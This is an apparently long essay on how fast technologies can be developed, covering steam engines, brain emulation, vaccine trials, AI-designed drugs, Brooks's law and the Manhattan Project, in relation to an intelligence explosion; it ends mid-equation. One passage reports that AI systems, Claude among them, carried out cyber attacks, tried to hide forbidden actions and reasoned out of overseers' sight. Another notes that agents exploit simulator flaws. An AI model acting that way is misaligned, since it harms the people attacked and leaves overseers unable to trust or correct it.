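For more than a century, people built, sold and improved steam engines without knowing what limited them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824, and physicists did not complete the basic laws of thermodynamics until around 1850.

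The builders of early steam engines had some science to work from. Newcomen's engine filled a cylinder with steam and sprayed in cold water to condense it, and atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. Experiments in the 1640s and 1650s had shown that the atmosphere exerts this pressure, and without that discovery the design would have been an odd thing to try.

After that, many of the improvements came from measurement. Around 1770 John Smeaton varied the parts of a small experimental engine one at a time, then built a full-sized one that did well over 50% more work per bushel of coal than a typical engine of the day. James Watt noticed that reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted most of the steam, so he condensed the steam in a separate vessel. From 1811 mine owners in Cornwall paid for monthly reports of how much water each engine raised per bushel,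 so every engineer could see whose changes had worked. The average amount raised per bushel roughly tripled in about thirty years.

Trial and error was enough partly because there was so much room for improvement. In its later form, Carnot's result limits efficiency to 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the steam and the condenser above absolute zero. With steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 30°C (303 K), the limit is about 19%. Newcomen's engines were around 1% efficient. Engineers could improve engines that far below the limit without knowing what it was. Theory became more valuable in the 1890s, when Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's work to design a new kind of engine.

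Sometimes understanding comes before the technology. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* cites the microchip, which nobody could have imagined in 1900 and which became possible only once quantum mechanics explained how semiconductors behave. Radio operators did use crystal detectors, a simple semiconductor device, decades before physicists could explain them, but it's hard to see how anyone would have got from those crystals to a microchip by tinkering.

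### The worm that nobody can simulate

Brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a particular brain on a computer, has gone much as Allen and Greaves expected. The obvious place to start was the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists in Cambridge had a computer by 1971 and hoped it would trace the worm's wiring. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough and switched to photographic prints and coloured pens, as Gerry Rubin, then a student there, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* (2026). They published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or *connectome*, in 1986.

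Simulating a nematode's brain has proved harder than it looked, and the problem is still open. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) describes several attempts. In 2004 a group in Hiroshima had a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head. The researchers didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so they had used machine learning to find values that gave the right reaction. A volunteer project called OpenWorm began in 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was starting a rival project, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He abandoned his project in 2012.

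The connectome shows which neurons connect, but a simulation also requires data on how strong and fast the connections are and how they change when the animal learns. Biologists map the connectome by photographing slices of a dead worm with an electron microscope, which can't measure any of these properties. The traditional method for living cells uses electrodes and can record only about three neurons at a time. Some signals also bypass the mapped connections. According to The Transmitter's *C. elegans* page, maps of which neurons influence one another look little like the connectome, although the connectome still helps to predict activity.

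Present-day simulations do more than the one from Hiroshima. BAAIWorm, a model by researchers in Beijing, connects a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and environment, and its worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does. More complex senses and behaviours will need further work, according to Peking University. In February, OpenWorm (2026) published a plan to extend its 302-neuron simulation to a complete virtual animal of 959 cells, with most of the design documents still in draft. None of these models passes the test that Asterisk proposes, which is to respond to any disturbance as a real worm would and to keep matching the real worm over time.

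Lifelike movement is a poor substitute for that test. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body. The researchers randomly connected the fly's 148 body sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of six legs. The creature walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's wiring can't have encoded how to walk. All the learning took place in the added network, and the researchers think a randomly connected set of neurons would have worked as well as the worm's.

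Work on real fly brains has gone further. In 2024 a large consortium completed the connectome of a female fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons, and Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a very crude simulation. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of contacts by one constant for the whole brain (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Even so, when they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. This is some support for Cannon. In flies, whose behavior depends largely on inborn wiring, structure alone reveals a surprising amount about function.

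Claims of a complete copy are premature, though. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had put an emulated fly brain in control of a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had released code for the brain model, which came from Shiu's 2024 work, but not for the new part, the link to the body. In September a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord appeared, with about 166,700 neurons according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most did not run all the way from the senses through the brain to movement. The fly in the best-known one had been overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

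AI has already sped up part of this work by doing most of the tracing that people in Cambridge did with pens, although volunteers and scientists still spent 33 person-years correcting the first fly map. Recording from living brains is harder to speed up. Light gets through only about three-quarters of a millimetre of tissue, so at present researchers can record the activity of a whole brain only in worms, flies and young fish. For a mouse or a person, they would have to infer the activity from structure, and they need to study the small animals to learn how.

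Progress since 1986 has been slow partly because few people have worked on the problem, and because the fluorescent proteins and microscopes needed to watch every neuron in a living worm became good enough only around 2013 to 2015. We also can't infer much about AI from this slow progress. In 2012 Michael Shermer wrote in his Scientific American article *In the Year 9595* that human-level AI was centuries away, partly because scientists had no idea how even this worm "thinks". AI has advanced even though they still have very little idea.

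### When trial and error is enough

During training, a language model tries to predict the next word of a text trillions of times. Each attempt takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing, a wrong guess hurts nobody, and every guess can be scored against the actual next word. Brain emulation has none of these advantages. Its data come from slow experiments on living animals. And as the digital sphinx showed, a model can score perfectly on behaviour while getting the brain entirely wrong.

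Trial and error can replace theory to the extent that attempts are cheap, quick, safe to fail and easy to evaluate. (Richard Nelson's conditions for know-how to grow quickly are similar.) Partial success also has to be detectable. A mediocre steam engine still pumps some water, so its builder can tell that he's on the right track. But a lump of uranium slightly too small to explode doesn't produce even a small explosion. Nobody would have spent years purifying uranium in the hope that something might happen, so physicists had to work out in advance that a bomb was possible.

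Technologies differ a great deal on these conditions, and the ratings here are rough judgements.

| Technology | Cheap? | Quick? | Safe to fail? | Easy to score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI models, most software | Yes | Minutes to days | Usually | Often |
| Industrial enzymes | Yes | Days to weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Robot skills learned in simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the simulation is accurate |
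| Batteries meant to last 15 years | Yes | No, because of ageing | Mostly | Capacity yes, lifetime no |
| The largest AI models | No | Months | Less and less | Partly |
| Preventive vaccines | No | Years | Partly | Only by counting infections |
| Nuclear power stations | No | Years | No | Yes |
| Emulations of human brains | No | No | Doubtful | No |

Outside computing, chemists have improved enzymes since the 1990s by making random changes to a gene, testing thousands of the resulting proteins, keeping the best and starting again. They often can't explain why the best ones work. The method gave industry useful catalysts long before anyone could design a good enzyme from theory, and Frances Arnold won a share of the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

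A technology can also move up the table. Cornish engineers didn't meet the safety condition very well, because high-pressure boilers sometimes exploded and killed people, but better boilers made later experiments less dangerous. An accurate simulation improves all four columns, but building one takes good theory or a lot of real measurements.

Trial and error may be becoming less adequate for developing AI. Developers can still test most new ideas on small models, so missing theory does little to slow the software side of an intelligence explosion. But large models can be more dangerous to test. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber attacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down where people could read it. Once a single failure could do serious harm, developers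 need to know how a system will behave before they run it, which may require much of the understanding they have so far managed without.

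## Experiments and trials that take calendar time

The length of each trial limits how fast trial and error can go. A software developer can often tell within minutes whether a change has worked, but a doctor who wants to know what a drug does to a lung disease over a year has to treat patients for a year. AI could plan the trial sooner and analyse the results faster, but the treatment would still take a year.

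### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, based his case against a sudden singularity on waits like this one. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, he imagined that people recognise the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly was replying to a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more. It then emails orders to laboratories that make short proteins, and two days later a courier delivers the parts of a microscopic machine that can build better machines. Kelly thought this scenario confused intelligence with work. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that anyone smart enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it.

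He argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading every biology paper ever published, because the papers don't contain all the necessary observations. He adds that experiments on cells take days, months or years because cells have a slow metabolism. A computer model of a cell could run much faster, but somebody would have to check it against experiments on real cells, which would still be slow.

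Kelly overstated the first point when he wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. Einstein worked out special relativity mostly by rethinking results that other physicists already had. *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, adds examples of people who had everything they needed for an invention and still missed it. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783.

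*Think Twice* also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, as evidence that a good mind needs surprisingly little information. But the participants had seen Napoleon's portrait before, so they only had to pick him out from the faces they knew. Those 42 pixels would have been useless for working out what an unfamiliar person looked like.

Kelly hoped AI would accelerate science significantly, and objected only to the idea that discoveries would be instant. His argument therefore supports a minimum development time much better than it supports his conclusion that readers needn't worry about a singularity in their lifetimes. To support that conclusion, he would have had to estimate how long the experiments and trials would take.

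### What researchers have to wait for

Many experiments can go no faster than the living things they study. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day. Mice live for two to three years, so testing whether a compound lengthens their lives takes about that long. Biologists can use worms instead, which live for a few weeks, but results in worms are less likely to apply to people.

Engineers face a similar wait when they need to know whether a product will last, but they can often shorten it with heat. Many chemical processes that wear out a product run faster at higher temperatures, by a factor of

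exp[(*E*/*B*) × (1/*T*use − 1/*T*test)]

where *E* is the energy barrier of the process, *B* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. Take a chip that wears out by a process with a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts. Testing it at 125°C instead of its normal 55°C speeds up the wear about 78 times, so seven weeks in the oven stand for ten years of use. The calculation fails if the heat starts some other process that would never have mattered at 55°C. Engineers who understand every way the chip can fail can trust the short test, so in this case more knowledge does remove some of the waiting.

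Rare events cause a different kind of delay. If a drug harms one person in 10,000, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* people is about e^(−*n*/10,000), which falls to 5% when *n* is 30,000. A trial of that size with no cases would therefore let researchers conclude, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in 10,000. Researchers can shorten this kind of wait by watching more people at once, whereas adding mice to a study of mouse lifespans doesn't make it finish sooner. Astronomers can't add more copies of our galaxy, and they have been waiting since 1604 for another exploding star in it that they can see with the naked eye.

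Finally, researchers queue for scarce instruments. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that particle physics depends on a few huge machines that take years to build, and that AI systems with new theories would have to compete for time on them. Funding a second machine can shorten the queue, but only once it has been built.

### The arithmetic of a fixed wait

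A simple formula gives the effect of such waits on a whole project. Let *s* be the share of the project's original length that nobody can hurry, and suppose AI does everything else *k* times faster. The waiting still takes *s* of the original time, and the rest now takes (1 − *s*)/*k*, so

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer eventually stops helping.

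A ten-year project with *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 100 would speed up by a factor of 1/(0.3 + 0.007), or about 3.3, and take about three years, nearly all of it waiting. Making the AI another ten thousand times faster, so that *k* was a million, would save less than a month. Halving *s* to 0.15 while leaving *k* at 100 would raise the speed-up to 6.3 and save about a year and a half. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has forecast a tenfold speed-up for biology as a whole, which would require *s* to be below 0.1 if biology were a single project.

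The formula assumes that the steps don't overlap, and that the faster project needs the same experiments as the slower one. Its result also depends heavily on what counts as waiting, because past projects include avoidable delays, like Whittle's years without money.

### A Covid-19 vaccine in 342 days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good case for the formula because its stages have exact dates. Most of the dates below come from the company president's testimony to Congress (Hoge, 2021, in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*) and a Moderna press release.

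| Date in 2020 | Stage | Days since sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Scientists settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for use in people | 27 |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch after testing it | 44 |
| 16 March | Phase 1 begins, to test safety and dose | 65 |
| 18 May | Moderna announces that the first eight volunteers tested have antibodies | 128 |
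| 29 May | Phase 2 begins, with 600 people | 139 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins, with 30,000 people, to measure protection | 198 |
| 30 November | Moderna asks for emergency authorisation | 324 |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise the vaccine | 342 |

Designing the vaccine took two days, or 0.6% of the total time. If an AI had designed the same vaccine instantly, authorisation would have come on 16 December instead of 18 December.

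We can estimate *s* from the waits imposed by the human body and the trial rules. In Phase 1, volunteers received two doses four weeks apart and then needed about two weeks to produce antibodies, a total of 42 days. Phase 3 had the same four weeks between doses, followed by the two months of observation that regulators wanted, about 88 days in all. These waits account for 130 of the 342 days, so *s* is about 0.38. With *k* = 100, the speed-up is 2.6, and the vaccine arrives after about 132 days, in late May.

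That date is optimistic because Moderna would have had to make vaccine and recruit 30,000 people a hundred times faster. Biology also set some of the manufacturing time, since a standard sterility test requires waiting 14 days for any microbes in a sample to grow.

In another respect the estimate is too cautious, because policy set the two months of observation. Krause and Gruber (2020) explained the policy for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. It asked that half the participants be at least two months past their last dose, and they linked such rules to public confidence in a vaccine. According to the FDA's (2020) briefing document for its advisers, the placebo group had 90 cases of Covid-19 by 7 November and the vaccine group had 5. The groups were the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 1 − 5/90, or 94%, of cases. Two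 weeks later the counts were 185 and 11, which still gave 94%. The extra two weeks added little to what was known about protection, but they gave doctors longer to look for side effects.

The trial also produced a result quickly because so many people were catching the virus. At a tenth of the infection rate, Moderna would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* lists the very high number of infections among the reasons for the record speed, along with heavy public and private investment.

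Some of that money paid for steps to overlap. Moderna began Phase 3 before Phase 2 had finished, and expanded production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The US government committed up to $955 million to the vaccine's development. But Moderna's chief executive recalls in the company's annual letter to shareholders (Bancel (2021), in *Moderna 2020 Shareholder Letter*) that it also deliberately slowed recruitment when too few volunteers from minorities had joined.

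Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in only two days because researchers had already done the relevant experiments. The company had worked on vaccines against related coronaviruses since 2015 and had made more than a hundred batches of messenger RNA for human trials in the previous two years. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Development Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* adds that scientists had already mapped the atomic structure of related viruses' spike proteins and found mutations that held the proteins in the right shape for a vaccine. HIV researchers had no such head start. Measured from the company's founding in 2010, Moderna's first authorised vaccine took more than ten years.

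### Research that fits inside a computer

In mathematics, making a conjecture, trying to prove it and checking each attempt can all be done on a computer, without waiting for cells or volunteers, so *s* is close to zero and the speed-up is close to *k*.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives an idea of how fast such a field can move. One of its examples is a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a set number of steps of each other. Between January and 7 October 2026, people replaced records in the table 192 times, changing 80 of its 126 entries. DeBardeleben warns that the table's older history is incomplete and that the count doesn't prove AI caused the burst.

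The cause is clearer for OpenAI's results. In May 2026 the company's AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. Up to 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof. In October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A computer has checked many of the proofs step by step.

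Scientists in most other fields can't work this way. DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything a scientist can do through a computer. He answers that there would be a "scarcity inversion", in which hypotheses, software and analysis become plentiful, while well-chosen questions, access to the physical world, well-supported conclusions, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision are scarce. In his example of a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions, AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to cut them to forty, the laboratory picks six to make, and the instrument schedule has room for two.

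DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument: very capable AI should also make it easier to choose questions and check conclusions. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something that reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement nobody has made. This is a more careful version of Kelly's point, but it is still an argument from a premise. DeBardeleben doesn't measure how much of a typical project the physical steps take up.

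Most AI research is closer to mathematics than to medicine, because its experiments run on chips. The research that would drive an intelligence explosion therefore has fewer slow steps than most of the research that is supposed to benefit from one, although training a large model can still take months.

### AlphaFold and fifty years of measurements

AI has since solved much of the protein problem in the scenario Kelly mocked. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and measuring that shape often took months or years. In November 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could. Less than two years later, the company had published predictions for around 200 million proteins.

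This is weaker evidence for thinkism than it looks, because AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had already measured. They came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures. AlphaFold also compared each protein with related ones from other species, using gene sequences that biologists had collected for other purposes. The training took less than two weeks, but it relied on half a century of measurements. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion.

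Kelly was right that the data had to come from experiments, but he underestimated how much AI could learn from existing data. Anyone who needs a protein's shape can now usually get a good prediction in minutes, so AlphaFold has reduced *s* in every later project that would otherwise have had to stop and measure it.

Hospitals have records on millions of patients, but those records can't include the effects of a drug that doesn't exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that such records show which things occurred together in the past, but can't reliably predict what will happen when somebody does something new without further assumptions. They recommend using old data to discard weak ideas before an experiment, rather than to replace the experiment.

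### AI-designed drugs in trials

In drug development, AI has mostly sped up the work that comes before the trials. One of the most advanced examples is rentosertib, an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used its software to choose the drug's target, a protein that nobody had linked to fibrosis, and to design the molecule. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*, early discovery took 18 months and required testing only 78 molecules. Insilico had the drug ready for testing in people in under two years, compared with the usual four to five.

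The trials have been slower. In the 12-week Phase IIa trial, 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo, and researchers measured how much air they could breathe out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports an average gain of 98.4 millilitres for patients on the highest dose and an average loss of 20.3 millilitres for those on the placebo. These results are encouraging, but each average comes from fewer than twenty people.

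Phase III will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the professor leading the trial expects approval to take three to four years if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). On that schedule, AI will have saved two or three years at the start of a project lasting about a decade. The 52 weeks of treatment are a quarter to a third of the remaining time. Most of the rest goes on recruiting patients, analysing data and regulatory review, which people could in principle do faster.

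Early trial results don't always hold up with longer treatment. In May 2025 Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, stopped developing a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Scans after a year had looked promising, but the benefit didn't last when patients took the drug for longer.

In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I, well above the usual rate. Only 4 of 10 had passed Phase II, the first test of whether a drug works, which is about the usual rate. The numbers are small, but AI seemed to have become good at designing safe molecules while being no better than people at choosing which biological process to target. Choosing better targets would save a lot of time because companies would run fewer trials of drugs that fail, even though each trial would take as long as before.

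### Choosing better experiments

*Think Twice* makes the same point about experiments in general. A more intelligent researcher might learn from ten experiments what a less intelligent one would learn from a thousand.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI research. It set eight problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on, and at least two human experts attempted each one. The experts and the AI models only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, one at a time on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models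 has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Because the experiments ran one after another, running fewer of them shortens the wait. If an AI needs *c* times fewer experiments in a row, the waiting shrinks from *s* to *s*/*c*, and the speed-up becomes 1/(*s*/*c* + (1 − *s*)/*k*). With *c* = 2.3, the ten-year project from earlier would take about 1.4 years instead of three, a much bigger gain than any increase in *k* could give.

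But the result may not carry over to slower sciences, because scoring an attempt in TasteVal typically took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. None of the 540 AI submissions the researchers classified contained a new invention. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, and that pace has shown no acceleration.

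Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models could predict the results of experiments before anyone ran them. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random noise. A researcher who can reliably predict a result doesn't need to wait for it.

### Simulation and smaller experiments

A good simulation makes such predictions routine and reduces *s* by replacing real tests. Kelly was right that somebody has to check the simulation at the speed of the real thing, but they don't have to repeat all the checks for every project. The United States, for example, hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. Its laboratories rely partly on simulations, which they can compare with measurements from more than a thousand earlier explosions. They trust the simulations much less for designs that differ a lot from anything they have tested.

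Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are especially good at finding flaws in a simulator, so a design may score well because of an error in the program. They would use simulations to filter ideas before a physical test, which still saves time if it keeps bad candidates out of long trials.

Some physical experiments also run faster when researchers make them smaller. *Think Twice* suggests replacing the weights that Galileo supposedly dropped from the Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber. An object's fall time is proportional to the square root of the height, so a drop from a millionth of the height takes a thousandth of the time. Shrinking experiments reduces *s* in parts of physics and chemistry, but it can't shorten a trial that has to check patients' lungs after a year.

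### Parallel trials and robotic laboratories

Running trials in parallel reduces *s* in two situations. It shortens the wait for rare events, as in the Covid-19 trial, and it lets a company test ten drugs at once when it would otherwise have tried them one after another. It doesn't help when the result of one trial determines the design of the next, as with the sequence of injections in current HIV vaccine research, and it can't make one patient's year of treatment shorter. (Coordinating the many researchers involved is a separate difficulty.)

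The supply of trial volunteers is also limited. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI to make this shortage worse in one way, because treatments tailored to small groups of patients leave fewer people eligible for each trial.

Robotic laboratories mostly increase *k*. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. The robot saved time by working through the night and choosing its own next experiment, but the reactions ran at their usual speed. *Think Twice* describes an automated system that tests 1,536 compounds at once. DeBardeleben thinks robots will help most where samples and procedures are standard, and much less in fields that depend on large facilities or unique observations.

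Fast experiments also need careful checking. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new.

### Early indicators of benefit

Trials can finish much sooner if doctors can measure something that reliably predicts the eventual benefit. In 2020 Moderna had to count infections because nobody knew what level of antibodies would protect people. By 2022 regulators had enough data to rely on antibodies. On 30 June the FDA advised manufacturers to update their Covid-19 boosters for new variants, and on 31 August it authorised the new versions, based on antibody measurements from people who had received a similar booster and tests of the new booster in mice. The update took 62 days, compared with 342 for the original vaccine. The early indicator had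 reduced *s*, and little of the difference came from faster thinking.

Relying on a misleading indicator can kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when a large trial counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients on one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

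Early indicators matter most for Kelly's hardest example, longer human lives, because a direct test would take decades. Researchers have built "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as chemical marks on DNA. Insilico Medicine says that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six clocks. Nobody has yet shown that people live longer when a drug lowers their reading. To find out, researchers would need to treat many people and wait to see when they die. If those people did live longer, later trials could rely on the clocks and take months.

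## Why more researchers do not shorten the work in proportion

Adding researchers can't shorten a year of treatment, and a team with a hundred times as many members doesn't finish the rest of a project in a hundredth of the time. In the formula for a fixed wait, *k* is how many times faster AI does everything else. Many forecasters expect a large *k* because a company with one AI researcher can run a million copies of it, but a million copies wouldn't do the work a million times faster.

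Some of the extra researchers repeat each other's work. In 1886 Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same cheap way to make aluminium, and in 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they will cover about 63 of them. Doubling the team to 200 raises that to about 87.

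The researchers could avoid the overlap by agreeing who does what, but that takes time, usually more in a bigger team. Coordination also can't remove steps that have to happen in order. Whittle's engineers, for example, couldn't learn from a failed turbine blade until it had failed.

### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, and it was late. His 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* states what is now called Brooks's law: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New programmers have to learn the project, and experienced ones have to stop work to teach them. A team of *n* people also has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 1,225 for fifty.

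Suppose ten programmers have one month of work left and their manager adds five more. If each newcomer spends that month learning and takes up half of a colleague's time, the team completes only 7.5 of the remaining 10 person-months and finishes about five days late. With two months of work left, adding five newcomers would let the team finish about five days early, not counting time spent in extra meetings.

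Brooks based the law mostly on his own experience and admitted that it was an oversimplification. Tarek Abdel-Hamid's simulations of a software project, published in 1989, support a weaker version. In the simulations, adding people late always raised the cost but didn't always delay the project.

Barry Boehm had better data, from 63 software projects. His results imply a normal schedule, in months, of roughly 2.5 times the cube root of the work in person-months. A project of 1,000 person-months would take about 25 months. Hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of its normal schedule, or about 19 months in this example, however many people worked on it. This apparent minimum development time is for human teams with the tools of the 1970s. It doesn't apply to a program that AI agents can write and test overnight.

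### What it costs to hurry

Outside software, economists have studied how much more a company pays to finish sooner. Around 1970 Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues asked managers at American firms what their innovations would have cost on faster or slower schedules. The managers thought that hurrying raised the cost, and that each further month saved cost more than the last. One curve with this shape is

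*C* = *V* × exp[*φ*/(*t*/*α* − 1)]

where *C* is the cost of finishing in time *t*, *V* is the cost with no hurry at all, *α* is the shortest possible time and *φ* sets how steeply the cost rises. With *φ* = 0.1, finishing in twice the shortest time costs only 11% more than *V*. Finishing within 20% of the shortest time costs 65% more, and finishing within 5% of it costs over seven times as much.

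Mansfield's evidence is much stronger for the rising cost than for any particular minimum time. The managers were estimating what would have happened on schedules they never tried, and a curve of this kind has a minimum time by construction.

Frederic Scherer, who had studied American weapons programmes, explained why hurrying is expensive. A company can start a later step before an earlier one has finished, but it has to redo work if the earlier result is a surprise. It can put more engineers on the same task, with diminishing returns. Or it can try several designs at once, expecting to discard most of them.

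The last method can save a lot of time. Suppose each design takes a year to test and has a one-in-four chance of working. A company that tests up to eight designs, one at a time, and stops at the first success will take 3.6 years on average and pay for 3.6 tests. If it tests all eight at once, it has the same 90% chance of success and knows the result after a year, but pays for eight tests. Testing another eight designs at the same time would raise the chance to 99%, but would still take a year. These figures assume that the designs fail for unrelated reasons. If all eight share the same mistake, testing them all is little more useful than testing one.

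In 1989 the management scholars Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool named the general problem "time compression diseconomies". They argued that a firm that spends on research at twice the rate for half as long will usually end up with less know-how than one that spreads the same spending over the full period. One of their examples was that a business student can't learn two years of material in one year just by doubling the effort. They were explaining why companies struggle to catch up with established rivals, and they supported their argument with examples rather than new measurements.

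### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme is the best evidence that enough money can shorten development. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, less than 32 months later. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and had cost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or around $35 billion in today's money.

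In May 1942 nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work, so the scientific leaders recommended pursuing five at once. Three separated the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one, and two used different kinds of reactor to make plutonium. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when a similar sprint could produce human-level AI, explains that having several methods gives a project more ways to spend its money usefully and makes a single failure less harmful.

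The project dropped one of the uranium methods, centrifuges, within months. It built huge plants in Tennessee for the other two, which cost about $512 million and $478 million. Neither plant was producing enough bomb-grade uranium on its own, so in 1944 engineers added a third, much cheaper plant and began passing uranium from one plant to the next for further enrichment. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from combining methods that had started out as alternatives.

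Engineers also overlapped steps. The chemical company DuPont began building the full-sized plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, before the pilot reactor had run. When the first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, it shut down within hours because one of the products of fission was absorbing neutrons. DuPont had included about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them solved the problem. Without the extra channels, the overlap could have delayed the project by months.

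But some steps still had to wait for earlier ones. The designers at Los Alamos planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun. In spring 1944 they received the first plutonium from the pilot reactor and found that its atoms split spontaneously so often that the bomb would fizzle before the pieces met. More physicists couldn't have made that measurement in 1943, because no reactor had yet produced the sample. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July and reorganised around implosion, which squeezes the plutonium from all sides. A small group had already been working on implosion since 1943, but the laboratory couldn't test a complete bomb until it had plutonium from Hanford, which made its first delivery in February 1945.

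Nobody tried the methods one at a time, so we can't say how much time the extra money saved. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the Tennessee and Hanford sites accounted for more than 80%. Cheap and abundant AI researchers would have reduced costs at Los Alamos far more easily than at Tennessee and Hanford.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

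Standard models of an intelligence explosion already allow for duplicated work. The equation in Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is typical:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

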